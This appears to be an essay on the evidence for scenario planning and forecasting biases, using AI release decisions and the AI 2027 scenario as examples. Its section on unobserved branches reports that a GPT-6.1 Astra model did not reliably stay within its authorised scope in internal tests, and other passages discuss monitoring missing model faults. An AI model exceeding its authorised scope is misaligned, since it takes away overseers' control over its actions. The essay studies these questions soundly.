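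In each of these comparisons, different people saw the two versions, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. One possible defence of the second group in Istanbul is that the question reminded them of a way relations could break down. If so, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the first group's was too low because they had failed to think of an invasion, a fairly obvious possibility at the time. The two figures alone can't show which group was closer to the truth.

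Other experiments suggest that the causal link in the story is one source of the error. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students rated "he is over 55 and has had a heart attack" as more probable than "he has had a heart attack". When the statement about age described a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, then adjust too little for the chance that the cause doesn't occur. A scenario contains a series of causes and effects, so a reader can make the same mistake at every step.

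People make this error much less often when the question is asked differently. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error. The share fell to 31% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A developer could use the same method by asking staff to estimate first how many of 100 models with a similar warning would have a real fault, then how many of those faults monitoring would miss, and then how many of the missed faults would stay dormant until the public had access. The last number shouldn't exceed the one before it, which is easier to see with counts than with a story.

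Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well did not strengthen the effect.

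If that holds for longer stories, a writer who gives careful reasons for each event may sway readers no more than one who makes the events easy to picture. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls *AI 2027* "undeniably vivid" and compares some of its passages to a thriller. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice-president, J. D. Vance. However, Carroll's students imagined a single outcome, and the second football result suggests that the effect doesn't spread to every related judgement.

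Tversky and Kahneman also explain why a story about a plan may make success seem more likely than it is. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The plan succeeds 48% of the time and fails 52% of the time. But every failure story includes an unlikely event, while the success story contains only likely ones. The most probable single failure, at the first step, has only a 10% chance. A reader who compares the success story with any one failure story will therefore find success more likely, although failure is more likely overall.

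They think scenarios can still stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on a probability. But they warn against using scenarios as the main way to judge how likely something is.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

A scenario exercise normally involves several stories, whose effects might cancel out. Consultants sell these exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years scoring experts' political forecasts, describes the sales pitch in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006). In the pitch, clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual, then write full stories about what could drive the world into each one.

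Tetlock tried the technique on experts and reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. After the exercise, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The book's main finding is that open-minded "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. In this exercise, though, the foxes' open-mindedness made their judgement worse, because they found merit in too many of the scenarios.

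Suppose the developer's staff write a convincing story for each state in the running example and then assign probabilities of 0.80 to a false alarm, 0.25 to a caught fault and 0.15 to a missed one. These add up to 1.20. Dividing each by 1.20 makes them sum to one but doesn't restore the original estimates, because the stories raised the probabilities of the unlikely states by a larger factor. With the rescaled probabilities, releasing now is worth about 21 and a staged release about 53, whereas releasing now led by one point before the stories were written.

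The same tendency can be useful when people start out overconfident. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, found in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. He suggested that scenarios use one bias, the pull of a detailed story, to counter another, overconfidence. The fault-tree experiments, in which people neglected causes missing from a diagram, are a similar reason to give neglected outcomes some extra weight, though the exercise offers no way to judge how much is enough.

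In experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a way to reduce the bias caused by explaining a single outcome. They asked some participants to explain a second outcome before making a prediction. This reduced the bias as long as the second outcome was plausible, even if it wasn't the direct opposite of the first. A planner who writes only one other branch should therefore choose a plausible one rather than a token disaster.

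Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. For example, a manager might approve a release described as having a "95% chance of no missed fault" but refuse the same release if it is described as having a "5% chance of a missed fault". Reducing this inconsistency is a benefit, but a manager can still make the same wrong decision under both descriptions.

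In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported a study of people closer to actual decisions, experts judging long-range investments in their own field. The experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how it did in the scenario they had just considered, but their overall confidence didn't reliably change. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. The shifts in opinion support Krier, because whoever picks the scenario influences the verdict. The preference for flexibility suggests that a varied set of scenarios can push people towards plans like a staged release, which is an improvement only when the flexibility outweighs its drawbacks.

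Unlike these experiments, a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency compared scenarios with the obvious alternative, teaching people to use probabilities. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, use decision trees and avoid the error seen in Tetlock's exercises of giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

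The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Scores range from zero, which is perfect, to two. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Over the first year's 85 questions, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still.

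Forecasters worked alone, worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. The table shows the simple average of the scores for these three arrangements, using questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

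Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to go on. Halfway through the time a question was open, that benefit was nearly gone, while the benefit of probability training lasted. This fits the idea that scenarios help people notice possibilities, which matters less once events have ruled most of them out. In the last week, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than untrained teams, 0.24 against 0.22, though a gap that small could be chance. Mellers and colleagues kept only probability training for the second year.

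The tournament is the best evidence because it used random assignment and real outcomes, but its forecasters predicted events about three months away on average, which is slightly different from choosing between plans, as a developer must. The scenario course also included decision trees and a warning about probabilities, so we can't tell how much the stories contributed. The untrained group had no other 45-minute activity in place of the course, so part of the gain may have come from extra attention to the task.

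According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision is mixed. Much of the support for the method comes from case histories like Shell's, which can't show how the company would have handled the oil disruption without scenarios. Together, the experiments suggest that scenarios widen the range of futures people take seriously, but they provide much weaker evidence that people then weigh those futures correctly.

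### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so people can check at least some of it. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised upwards. If progress ran at a constant 65% of that pace from April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to about February 2029.

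Publishing such a grade is useful in a field with so few resolved forecasts, but the grade would be more credible if somebody else had done it. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent tests of influential AI models and forecasts, which would also help with Krier's complaint about selective scoring. A grade for the speed of technical progress is also little evidence of whether the political forecasts are accurate, and the endings depend heavily on politics.

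The forecasts for 2025 belong to the part of the story before the vote, which both endings share. Someone could accept all of it and still think that both endings would be disastrous, or that neither would. Bayes' rule shows why the grade can't separate two such views:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | first view) / P(evidence | second view)

If both views predict the same events for 2025, the fraction equals one and the odds between them don't change. Max Harms and the AI Futures Project could receive the same grade for 2025 while disagreeing about whether a slowdown would work.

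Early events can still matter indirectly. If China's AI companies turned out to be a year behind instead of two months, a slowdown would hurt the United States less than the story assumes. If people could still read the models' reasoning, researchers would have a better chance of catching a fault. A reader can use evidence like this to revise the endings, but has to work out how it affects each one, because a high overall grade for the shared part of the story doesn't carry over to the rest.

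Waiting for a real committee to vote won't settle the matter either, because people would see only what followed the option it chose. If it slowed down and things went well, people could still argue that continuing would have gone just as well.

### The branch nobody observes

OpenAI has already left several such branches unexplored. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, in addition to restricting the model's cyber capabilities. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

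If no serious attack had followed from the limited release of Astra, the restrictions might have prevented one, or nobody might have been going to attempt one with Astra. The outcome alone wouldn't show which explanation was right. Similarly, the public will never see what an October release of GPT-6.1 would have done. In any single case, we can observe only the result of the choice somebody made. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

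Options differ in how much the developer can learn afterwards about the alternatives. In the running example, a staged release earns 70, 50 or −30 depending on the state, so the developer learns which state it was in. It can then look up what an immediate release would have earned, although that figure is still assumed rather than measured. Holding the model back earns 30 in every state, so the developer learns nothing about whether it was right to hold.

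This can distort the lessons people draw from many decisions. Suppose 100 developers are in the same position. If all of them release immediately, about five suffer a visible loss of 400. If all of them hold, about 80 give up 70 points each for no benefit and five avoid a disaster, but nobody can tell which are which. Someone who counts only visible failures will conclude that holding always works. A company whose sales fall during the delay may conclude that holding is useless, because it can't see whether it avoided a disaster.

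Developers can recover some of the missing information. A company that holds a model back can keep testing it in simulations, as long as the tests are safe. It can also watch a competitor that releases a similar model, though the two companies' models, safeguards and customers will differ. When a company has more approved applicants than it wants to admit at once, it can choose the first group by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. This would give a fair estimate of how access affects the applicants, but it would miss most of the harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who could be anywhere.

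### What could be scored

One way to test judgements about a branch is to make conditional forecasts before anyone chooses it. The developer's staff might estimate the chance of an alert in the first month if it releases the model in stages, and the chance that a competitor launches a similar model within three months if it holds the model back. Once the developer has chosen a branch, it scores the forecasts for that branch and cancels the rest. Each decision tests only one branch, but after many decisions each forecaster has a record on several kinds.

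These forecasts can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the developer uses the extra test that flags 80% of faulty models, and releases immediately only after a clean result. About 1.3% of the models it releases will have a fault that monitoring misses. A forecaster who puts the chance at 1.3% "if we release" will have an excellent record. But if the chief executive uses that figure to justify releasing every model without the test, the rate will be 5%. The 1.3% figure covers only models the developer chooses to release, whereas the chief executive needed to know the risk of releasing models regardless of what the test would show. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by stating what evidence the developer will have when it decides.

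Rare outcomes also take too long to score. In the running example, the better choice changes between a 5% and a 6% chance of a missed fault, and telling those rates apart reliably would take roughly 3,000 comparable releases. Distant outcomes have a similar problem. Tetlock asked experts some questions about national borders and nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1997, and couldn't score them all until 2022.

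Intermediate signposts come sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would force a planner to revise any scenario in which advanced AI is still far away. In the dispute with Krier, one of the plan's authors similarly invited critics to forecast when AI would pass specified milestones, allowing "never" as an answer. People who disagree about whether to believe in superintelligence can still compare forecasts of this kind.

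The most useful signposts are events whose probability differs between branches. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a real fault. A second, independent team runs new tests, which would produce the same warning 60% of the time if the fault is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the warning appears again, the chance of a real fault rises to 60%. A signpost with the same probability in both cases would leave the chance at 20%, however dramatic the event.

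To test whether writing branches helps planners understand a situation, researchers would have to assign planners to different methods at random. Scored forecasts can show who understands the situation, but not whether the branches helped. Researchers could give every planner the same description of a staged release with a few hidden gaps, such as a missing definition of what counts as an alert. Some planners would write out three branches, while the others would spend the same amount of time listing arguments for and against the release. Judges who didn't know who had used which method would then count the gaps each planner found.

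Such a trial would test the claim, made by supporters of scenario scrutiny, that writing the story reveals weak points in a plan. It needn't be very large. If 30% of the people who list arguments notice the missing definition and 45% of the people who write branches do, about 160 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Mellers and colleagues had an average of 177 in each of their groups. The trial would need more people if the planners worked in teams, because the number of independent results would then be closer to the number of teams than to the number of people.

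Researchers could follow the same planners for several months and also score their forecasts. A group that wrote branches might find more gaps in the plan but still overestimate the probability of unlikely branches, as Tetlock's experts did. In that case, planners could first write branches to improve the plan, then set them aside and estimate the probabilities from past cases.
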